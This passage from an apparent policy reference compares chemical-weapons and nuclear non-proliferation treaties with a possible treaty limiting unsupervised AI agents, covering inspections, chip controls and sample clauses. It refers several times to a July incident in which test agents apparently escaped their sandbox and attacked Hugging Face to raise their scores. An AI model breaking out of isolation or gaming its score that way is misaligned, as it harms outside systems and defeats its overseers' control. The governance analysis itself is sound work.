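The rules for challenge inspections also protect the inspected state by letting it restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products. Inspectors can then confirm that the sample contains no nerve agent without learning what else is in it. A similar rule would suit AI companies. An inspector could run the treaty's reference tasks on a model and report only whether it is above the limit, without publishing its scores or how it works. Letting the company log off its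 computers, however, would defeat the inspection, because the agent runs on them.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover sites that states have declared. To reach other sites, the convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another party's territory, and that party may not refuse. Wasil and colleagues explain that the OPCW's Executive Council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The council has 41 members, so blocking an inspection takes 31 votes.

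The inspected state gets 12 hours' notice, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the treaty annex that sets out how the state can delay entry. The state may dispute the boundary of the site and need not let inspectors inside until 108 hours after they reach the country, which is five days after the notice. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits, search departing vehicles within agreed limits, and take air and soil samples around the edge of the site, but they may not search people who leave.

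A five-day delay before inspectors get access is tolerable for chemicals, since tonnes of nerve agent are hard to remove unnoticed and traces can stay in the soil. It is far too long for an AI agent. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive that an employee could carry past the inspectors. The company could also use the five days to overwrite the original copy.

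No state had ever requested a challenge inspection when the British government wrote its guide. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have asked for one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria.

There is no official explanation for this, but the procedure suggests several possible reasons. The accusing state must identify the site and set out the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy. If inspectors then find nothing, the accused government can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also expect a demand for access to one of its own laboratories. And states have had less confrontational options, such as using the OPCW's fact-finding missions or inviting its experts to examine samples from an attack on their own territory.

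The threat of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though this is hard to show because nobody has requested one. Someone drafting a treaty on agents should not rely on that threat. It would be safer for the inspectorate to visit some randomly chosen sites at short notice, so that no government has to make an accusation first.

### The convention's record

The convention's great success is that states destroyed the weapons they admitted to having. Eight of the convention's 193 parties declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents and have destroyed all of it, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last item, a sarin rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

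Syria shows how much a state can leave out of its declaration. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. UN and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks that killed or injured thousands, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and its ally Russia denied this. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had suspended any member's.

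Most of the hidden programme came to light only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in 2024. The new government gave inspectors access. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports more than 100 further suspected sites. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's vote, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Since then inspectors have verified the destruction of 42 bombs, and Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

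Investigators established that Syria had used chemical weapons, but no one found the remaining stock until years later. Use was easier to prove because attacks leave victims, witnesses and samples, while a locked warehouse leaves very little evidence. A hidden AI agent would be at least as hard to find as a hidden chemical shell until it did something visible, and people who fear a permanent loss of control would consider that too late.

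The cases involving Novichoks, a family of nerve agents, show what it takes to establish who was responsible for an attack. In 2018 a Novichok attack in England led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and in 2020 another Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain blames Russia for both in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, and Russia denies responsibility. A laboratory can identify the poison, but linking it to a government takes witnesses, travel records and intelligence.

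To attribute an attack, inspectors also need the authority to name the culprit. Ukraine says it has documented more than 12,500 Russian uses of munitions containing hazardous chemicals. Three OPCW missions confirmed riot control agents in samples that Ukraine supplied, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). In November 2026 Britain was still asking other states to support an independent OPCW effort to identify those responsible. A drafter of a treaty on AI agents should give its inspectorate that authority from the start. Tracing an attack is hard even for a company with all the records, as OpenAI's late discovery of the July break-in showed.

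The 2018 Novichok attack in England also tested how quickly states could amend the lists. Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time, though the general purpose criterion already banned their use as weapons. States added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time they had changed the lists. The addition took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If AI agents' time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

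The convention has a simplified procedure for such changes. If the Executive Council recommends one and no party objects within 90 days, it passes without a vote and takes effect 180 days later. Even this procedure takes nine months, during which AI agents' horizons would grow almost fivefold. The lists have probably fallen behind again. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed Navalny in 2024 with the toxin epibatidine, and the only toxins on Schedule 1 are ricin and saxitoxin. In October 2026 Britain backed a plan for a network of laboratories that can identify such poisons, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

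A treaty on agents therefore needs a broad rule that applies to new designs immediately and should use lists mainly to decide who files declarations and receives inspectors. If a list is slow to change, inspectors will look in the wrong places for a while, but new designs will still be illegal.

### The same devices applied to agents

Each part of the convention has a possible counterpart for AI agents, though some fit much better than others.

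| Chemical device | Version for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose criterion | An agent is forbidden unless its purpose is permitted and its tools and number of copies match | The owner's purpose may be harmless when the agent's behaviour is not |
| Schedule 1 | A list of designs with almost no honest use, such as agents built to spread to other people's computers | A developer can alter a design until it no longer matches the description |
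| Schedules 2 and 3 | Declarations for agents that attack software, and at a higher level for general coding agents | The number of copies can change within minutes |
| Declared plants | Declared developers and large operators | Anyone with an open-weight model can build an agent |
| Mass balance | A comparison of a company's records with its use of chips | Copies of a model do not add up as tonnes do |
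| Managed access | Tests that reveal only whether a model is above the limit | Inspectors need the computers switched on |
| Challenge inspection | Immediate access to servers and records | The accused can delete or move files in seconds |

Mass balance is the part of the convention that applies least well to AI. A plant that sells nine tonnes of a chemical no longer has them, so its production, sales and stock figures have to agree. But a company that hands over its model's weights still has the model, so there is no shortfall to reveal the transfer.

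The duty to apply the ban to people and companies, including by making the banned conduct a crime, is easier to carry over to an AI treaty. Private companies build most AI agents, so a ban without this duty would miss nearly everyone it was meant to cover.

The convention's trade rules could also carry over, at least on paper. Parties may send Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only to other parties. To send Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party, they need a certificate of the chemicals' intended use and the recipient's promise not to pass them on. An agent treaty could similarly restrict the sale of access to the most dangerous agents, although this would not limit access to agents whose weights are published.

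*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a published draft that draws on both the chemical and nuclear treaties. It would forbid developing, deploying, transferring, possessing and using AI systems above a limit on computing, which starts at 10²⁴ operations, about a thirty-sixth of the estimate for Llama 3.1. Its ban is as broad as the convention's, but it leaves out the convention's central idea, the exception for peaceful purposes. A computing limit is far easier to check than intentions, although it applies equally to a hospital's model and a terrorist's.

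### A purpose-based sample clause

The version below applies the chemical approach to the sample clause. It is an invention for this reference, and the earlier definitions of a covered agent and of supervision still apply:

> (1) No state may develop, keep, transfer or run a covered agent for unsupervised use, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so, unless the agent serves a permitted purpose and its tools, permissions and number of copies fit that purpose. (2) The permitted purposes are commercial, scientific, medical and other peaceful work; defending computer systems with their owners' consent; and testing agents in isolation. (3) Entering a computer system without its owner's consent is never a permitted purpose. (4) The weights and scaffold of a prohibited agent each count as a prohibited agent, even when stored separately.

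Suppose the shop's coding agent has a ten-hour time horizon and the programmer has turned off every approval prompt. The earlier version of the clause forbids this. The new version allows it, because fixing a tax fault is ordinary commercial work and the agent needs to edit files and run tests to do it.

If the agent could also rent servers and read customers' bank passwords, its permissions would no longer fit the job, and the shop would be in breach. The rule is useful and close to what a careful security engineer would recommend. But companies would soon learn to describe the purpose as "general software engineering", which fits almost any tool. A software firm with a thousand customers could justify a thousand copies. An inspector would need to know a lot about each business to tell whether it had too many copies.

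The clause now in effect bans misuse rather than autonomy. That will satisfy someone who mainly fears criminals, but it does little to address Cohen's concern that a dangerous agent could start out on a legitimate task. OpenAI's agents in July had a permitted purpose, since the company was testing them in what it believed was isolation. The new clause would have allowed the test until it became clear that the agents could get out.

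Suppose a hospital uses an agent to guard its network at night. When the agent notices an intruder, it cuts off the infected machines and issues itself new passwords. Once a week it also attacks the hospital's own systems to look for weak points. The earlier clause might have made the agent wait for a human to approve the new passwords, because the annex to that clause might list obtaining passwords. Under the purpose-based clause the agent can act at once, so the chemical model produces a better rule in this case.

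If the agent then traces the attack to a rented server abroad and disables the server, it breaks paragraph 3, even if this was the quickest way to protect the patients. The command may differ from the one the agent used in its weekly exercise only in the target's address. The convention treats tear gas the same way. Police may use it on rioters, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare. Police forces and spy agencies would surely want an exception to paragraph 3, and the dispute over tear gas in Ukraine suggests that a drafter should keep any such exception very narrow.

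An inspector who compared the hospital's agent with a criminal's could find the same weights, scaffold and tools. With chemicals, quantity helps to tell such cases apart, because testing gas masks takes far less nerve agent than arming an army. With software, one copy may be enough for an attack. The inspector would have to rely on evidence of use, such as instructions, lists of targets and records of past actions. A military unit could keep an attacking agent for years under the label "defence", and an inspector might never be able to disprove that label from the files alone.

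### Structure, commerce and the agent's own goals

The schedules work partly because a chemical has a fixed structure. Sarin has the same arrangement of atoms in every laboratory, so an inspector with the right instrument can recognise it without trusting the owner. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the verification of arms treaties has relied on such physical measurements. Under one missile treaty, for example, inspectors distinguished two outwardly identical missiles by the neutrons they gave off. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think their methods can yet provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

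The contrast is a matter of degree, since chemists can also alter a molecule so that a list no longer covers it. But making and testing a new nerve agent takes a skilled laboratory, and the altered molecule stays the same afterwards. An AI agent's scaffold and permissions are easy to change at any time.

Commercial demand is the larger problem. Chemical companies could give up nerve agents and mustard gas at very little cost because hardly anyone bought them for anything but weapons. The treaty uses this as a test, counting a plant as a weapons facility if it makes a chemical that has weapon uses and no legitimate use above one tonne a year, with exceptions for small plants and unavoidable by-products. Unsupervised agents would never meet such a test. Customers buy them because they work without supervision, so a ban on autonomy would take away much of what those customers pay for.

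Supporters of the chemical model can fairly reply that the convention also covers a huge industry that sells poisons. By 2013 some 80 states had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites under it. Customers sometimes buy a chemical because it is toxic, as with weedkiller or the chlorine that kills germs in a reservoir. The OPCW notes that a herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if someone used it intentionally to harm people or animals, yet farmers still buy herbicides. A treaty on AI could perhaps draw a similar distinction between an agent that does accounts and one that robs banks.

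That argument is convincing for misuse but much weaker for loss of control. Chlorine is released only by someone's decision or by accident, so the general purpose criterion can be based on the intentions of whoever holds it. An agent may pursue something that neither its developer nor its user intended, as many of the July agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to get a better score. Asking the owner about the agent's purpose would not have revealed that danger, even if the owner had answered honestly.

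A drafter who wants to prevent both dangers could keep the purpose rule and apply the earlier supervision rule to the few actions that are most dangerous regardless of who orders them, such as starting other agents, copying weights or obtaining passwords to new systems. The hospital's agent could still cut off infected machines by itself. It would have to wake someone up before obtaining new passwords, unless the hospital had limited it in advance to replacing passwords on the hospital's own machines and the treaty explicitly exempted that action.

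## What nuclear non-proliferation offers a drafter

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical is legal depends largely on its purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) depends more on keeping track of material, because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to produce. The chips that run AI agents are also hard to produce, which is a large part of why the NPT is an appealing model. But the NPT also lets five states keep nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else, and a drafter has to decide whether an AI treaty should include a similar exception.

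### The bargain, article by article

In UNODA's text of the treaty, Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the other states to acquire them. Both articles also cover "control over" the weapons. Those words would be useful in an AI treaty because they could apply to a customer who rents an agent without owning a copy.

Article III requires the non-nuclear states, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or with equipment designed for processing it, unless the material will be under safeguards. A non-nuclear state that wants to buy reactor fuel therefore has to accept inspections.

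The treaty leaves the details of inspection to agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state has up to 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its agreement into force.

Articles IV and V contain the rewards. All parties have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those with the technology must help to spread it. Article V also promises cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Some engineers at the time hoped to use these explosions to dig canals, an idea nobody pursues now.

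Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to disarm, but it sets no deadline. More than half a century later, in January 2025, nine states had an estimated 12,241 warheads between them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Article X lets a state withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

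The treaty is also extremely hard to amend, and no amendment has ever passed. A change needs the votes of most parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the IAEA's 35-member board.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with accounts of nuclear material, much like the mass balance at a chemical plant. The operator records what arrives, leaves and stays, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, measure some of the material themselves and send samples to a laboratory. They also check the operator's measuring equipment, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

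If inspectors find 3 kg less plutonium than the accounts show, someone may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. In a large plant, measurement error can hide a large theft. If an operator handled 5,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 50 kg even if nobody had stolen any.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear fuel between visits. After counting the fuel in a container, they can seal the lid, and if the seal is intact when they return, they don't have to count the fuel again. Cameras show whether anyone has moved the containers. If the cameras stop and the inspectors can't return, the old count gradually becomes less reliable.

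The inspections may be scheduled or come at short notice. In 2025, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That averages about ten days per facility.

How often IAEA inspectors visit depends partly on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also has target times for detecting a diversion, which roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. For uranium, both the significant quantity and the target times depend on the share of uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction.

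| Material | Significant quantity | Usual target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These figures are less scientific than they look. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about who might be making the bomb. If the IAEA, which Moore describes as chronically underfunded, adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group proposed the agency's detection goals in 1977 as provisional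 guidelines. The quantities are still in use. A provisional eight-hour limit on AI agents would probably become just as hard to change once budgets and inspection schedules depended on it.

The same advisers also set goals for the chance of catching a diversion and the chance of a false alarm. An AI treaty needs both figures, because without them a government can't tell whether an inspection that finds nothing is good evidence of compliance.

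### What changed after Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had safeguards in force. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they already visited. Until then, they had checked the material Iraq declared and had few ways to look for anything else.

In response, the IAEA set out to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement between a state and the agency. It requires the state to report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and on related research and manufacturing even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors get access to more places and can take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared work.

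If a state has both agreements in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did for a state in 1999. Under the older agreement alone, it can draw that conclusion only about the material the state has declared.

But the Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that states can decline to ratify, and Iran has not ratified it. A drafter of an AI treaty should therefore put the right to search for undeclared sites in the main text, because a government with something to hide is unlikely to agree to it later.

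### States that stayed out, and one that left

Inspection is lightest in the countries that have nuclear weapons. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which have them and never joined the NPT, the IAEA inspects only specified facilities and materials. In the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, it inspects selected facilities that their governments have offered, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

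North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only the one remaining day applied. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The other parties have never settled whether it legally left.

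This kind of quick move from apparent compliance to possession is called breakout. The three months' notice was meant to give other governments time to respond, but they had more than three years between North Korea's announcement of withdrawal and its test, and still did not stop it. An AI treaty will need stricter terms for leaving and governments willing to act on them.

The NPT's record is still better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is probably only part of the reason, because bombs are expensive and some countries relied on an ally's weapons instead.

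### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues explain that the IAEA cannot punish a country itself. Its board can only refer a case to the Council, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

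In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, although IAEA reports showed that Iran was still complying. As American sanctions tightened, Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons and far above the deal's limit of 3.67%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

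Since then the inspectors have been able to visit only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a report that AFP saw on 13 November, the agency admitted that it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted its declared material. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stock of highly enriched uranium for about 18 months, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The usual target is to detect a diversion of such material within one month.

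Iran insists that its programme is peaceful. On 18 November Iran, Russia and China declared that inspections could fully resume only once attacks and threats of attack had ended. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that on 23 November a senior Iranian lawmaker said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal from the NPT quickly if the country's leaders chose to leave. Members had already registered bills.

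Iran still has a duty to admit inspectors even though its enemies have attacked it. But a government will hesitate to declare its most important sites if it thinks the declaration will help someone to bomb them. Under an AI treaty, states would have to declare their largest data centres, which would also be attractive targets. The treaty should therefore forbid attacks on declared sites, although this would protect them only if governments kept their word.

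### The 2026 review conference

The parties review the NPT about every five years. The latest conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third failure in a row. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward.

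The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process as a separate decision. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked an attempt to agree on the process alone. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) argues that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, which also caused the previous two to fail. Chatham House suspects that the conference might have failed for another reason even without the Iran dispute.

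The negotiators had already cut a great deal to try to reach agreement, including criticism of the growth of nuclear arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the American-Russian arms treaty that expired in February. They also cut a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That removal is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that states will agree to keep human control over coding agents.

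The treaty's legal duties still apply after a failed conference. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they could not expect others to keep their promises if they neglected their own duty to disarm. The next review is due in 2031. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain.

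### Who compares AI with nuclear weapons, and why

Researchers draw on this history for very different purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and sorts them into four groups.

Zaidi and Dafoe use the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, to show that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical ideas politically possible. Ord warns AI developers against counting on a secret lead to give them time for safety work, citing the Manhattan Project, whose secrecy Soviet spies defeated.

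Other proposals address rivalry between states. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage discourages any country from trying to dominate through superintelligence. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", leading states would regulate their own AI, share its benefits and limit outside countries' access to chips.

The third group designs international institutions, often starting from the IAEA. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would let a limited number of actors have advanced AI under rules on using it and sharing its benefits. The remaining papers draw on domestic nuclear safety rules, for example to decide who should pay for a catastrophic AI accident.

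Critics object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical object. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. AI also changes faster than institutions usually do. Others point out that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its own rules, so even an exact copy of it for AI might work poorly.

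Hatz answers that comparing two very different things can still be useful. A comparison can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

That is a good defence of the research, but it helps a drafter less. An NPT article copied into a new treaty has to work in its new setting, so the differences between the two settings matter a great deal. It makes more sense to judge the articles one at a time than to accept or reject the analogy as a whole.

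### Controlling a scarce input

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the most useful to a drafter, especially its rule on supply. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that wanted AI chips would have to accept inspection of the data centre that received them. The rule would also cover private companies, because they need the same chips. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that verification could be manageable if it focused on hardware.

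*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside a monitored facility.

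The 16-chip rule is a rough counterpart to the significant quantity. Sixteen H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about two years at full speed to reach the draft's upper limit, while a thousand would take about 12 days. Inspectors usually allow a month for plutonium, but they would have to check chips more often than every 12 days if someone could divert a thousand unnoticed.

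These figures apply to training, and running a finished model takes far less equipment. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, would fit in the memory of 11 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 16-chip rule would still allow enough chips to run an unsupervised agent built on a model of that size. Chip controls therefore suit a ban on developing powerful agents much better than a ban on running them.

Uranium's enrichment level also indicates its likely use. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to no more than about 5%, so a state with a stock enriched to 60% needs to explain it. The same chip, however, can run a forbidden agent or a chatbot, so inspectors would have to check what chips were doing as well as where they were. Controlling chips also would not recover model weights that someone has already published.

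### Permitted and forbidden states

Copying the NPT's two classes of state would be much harder to justify. The division rests on the idea that fewer nuclear states means less danger. That reasoning might suit someone who mainly fears that criminals or hostile governments will misuse AI agents, but not someone who fears that the agents will escape, because an agent is no safer when the government that owns it was among the first to test one.

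Choosing the date that separates the classes would also be difficult. The NPT's cut-off was already 18 months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to qualify. A future cut-off for AI agents would give every ambitious country a reason to pass the limit before then, while a past one would permanently favour whoever was ahead.

American companies made the only two publicly released models known to have time horizons above eight hours on METR's best estimates. China would have little reason to accept a rule that gave the United States alone the right to run such agents unsupervised. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it appeared to preserve American dominance. They think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

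The division would also affect ordinary business. A country that renounced unsupervised agents would give up a tool that its companies' foreign competitors used every day, whereas most countries that renounced nuclear weapons had no everyday use for them.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is unequal in a fairer way. The United States and China would start as the only members of its governing council, but both would have to obey the same limits as everyone else. Other countries might still resent not having a vote, but they would not be promising to forgo something that the council's members kept.

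### Sharing the benefits

Article IV works, as far as it does, because a country can have nuclear electricity without a bomb. The separation is imperfect because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, weapons material, and the treaty does not forbid enrichment. Iran has long relied on its right to peaceful nuclear technology while building up a stock of enriched uranium that could be turned into bombs.

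With AI agents, the useful product and the dangerous one may be the same file, so the best counterpart to a power station is probably supervised use. Companies in the leading countries could run the models on their own servers and let foreign customers use them with approvals switched on. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could get help with its records without receiving the model's weights.

This would also make the hospital dependent on a foreign company that could raise its prices or cut it off during a political dispute. A drafter could require fair prices and continuous service, but promises like these have been hard to keep, and the NPT's members still disagree about peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

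### No agreed danger

Many critics of the analogy argue that governments took nuclear weapons seriously because of Hiroshima, and that AI has produced no comparable shock. The July break-in at Hugging Face was alarming and unusually well documented, but it was far less destructive. Governments still disagree about whether AI agents could permanently escape human control.

History weakens this objection. The Baruch Plan failed soon after Hiroshima, and the NPT did not open for signature until 23 years after the bombing. Shared horror did not produce a treaty until the superpowers also saw an advantage in restraint.

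States might therefore support an AI treaty for different reasons. Scher and colleagues think that a halt could attract governments that worry about unemployment, war or terrorism rather than about AI systems taking over. These governments could sign the same treaty but might later disagree over exemptions, since a government that mainly fears terrorists will see little wrong with its own army using AI agents.

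### A sample clause with two classes of state

The version below follows the NPT closely. It is an invention for this reference, and the earlier definitions of a covered agent and of supervision still apply:

> (1) A permitted state is one in which a developer publicly released, before 1 July 2026, an AI agent with a best-estimate 50% time horizon of eight hours or more. (2) A permitted state shall not transfer a covered agent, its weights or unsupervised control over it to anyone in another state, or help another state develop one for unsupervised use. (3) No other state may develop or acquire a covered agent for unsupervised use, run one without supervision, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do so. (4) These other states shall place all large groups of AI chips under inspection, and no state shall supply such groups to them without inspection. (5) Permitted states shall offer the others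 supervised use of covered agents on fair terms, and shall negotiate in good faith to end unsupervised use everywhere.

On METR's figures, the United States would be the only permitted state unless another government could show that one of its companies had also passed the limit before the cutoff date. A shop in Chicago could let its ten-hour coding agent fix the sales tax fault with every approval turned off, while a competitor in Toronto would need a person to approve the important steps.

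The clause would not have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI is an American company, so it could have run the same agents in the same faulty isolation without breaking the rule or admitting inspectors.

A better version keeps the control of chips and the shared benefits but drops the two classes. It too is an invention for this reference:

> (1) No state may run a covered agent without supervision, develop one for unsupervised use, or let anyone under its jurisdiction do either, except in isolated tests that the inspectorate has approved. (2) Every state shall place all large groups of AI chips under inspection, and no state shall supply chips to any such group that is not under inspection. (3) States whose companies sell covered agents shall offer other parties supervised use of them on fair terms.

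Under this version, nobody could have unsupervised agents above the limit except for approved tests. OpenAI would have needed permission for its July runs, and inspectors could have asked how well the sandbox was sealed. The inspectors might still have missed the flaw in the package service. But if the treaty had also required OpenAI to report the first alert, on 27 June, the company would no longer have decided alone whether to continue.

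## Checking compliance in data centres

The last version of the sample clause puts every large group of AI chips under inspection and forbids running a powerful agent without supervision. To enforce it, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether anyone has used them for a large training run, which models a site holds, and whether the agents running there wait for human approval. Researchers have made good progress on finding chips and detecting training runs, but very little on checking whether agents wait for approval, which a ban on autonomy depends on.

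### The most detailed design

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers inspection more fully than any other published proposal. It aims to prevent superintelligence, so it limits training but not autonomy. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections under an Executive Council, where the United States and China would each have a veto.

The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also set a limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that exist when it takes effect. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit all its code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

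These limits would weaken if research continued, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in three years a training run of about 4 × 10²² operations could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so this may be feasible. They admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

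The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Programmers could therefore probably keep writing scaffolds that make existing models more autonomous.

Earlier drafts had fewer provisions for checking compliance. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty relied on governments to report their own large concentrations of chips and left the inspection agency to later negotiations. The current draft also differs from an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It.

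| | 2023 treaty | Previous version of the current draft | Current draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, regulation above 10²¹ | Ban above 10²⁴, reporting above 10²² | Ban above 10²⁴, permission needed above 10²² |
| If the inspectorate does not reply to a request to train | No rule | The developer may start after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | The developer may not start |
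| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Register of groups with more computing power than 16 H100s | The same, but a group with more memory than 16 H100s also counts |
| Inspection body | To be negotiated | International Superintelligence Agency | Coalition Technical Body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | To be negotiated | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China jointly |

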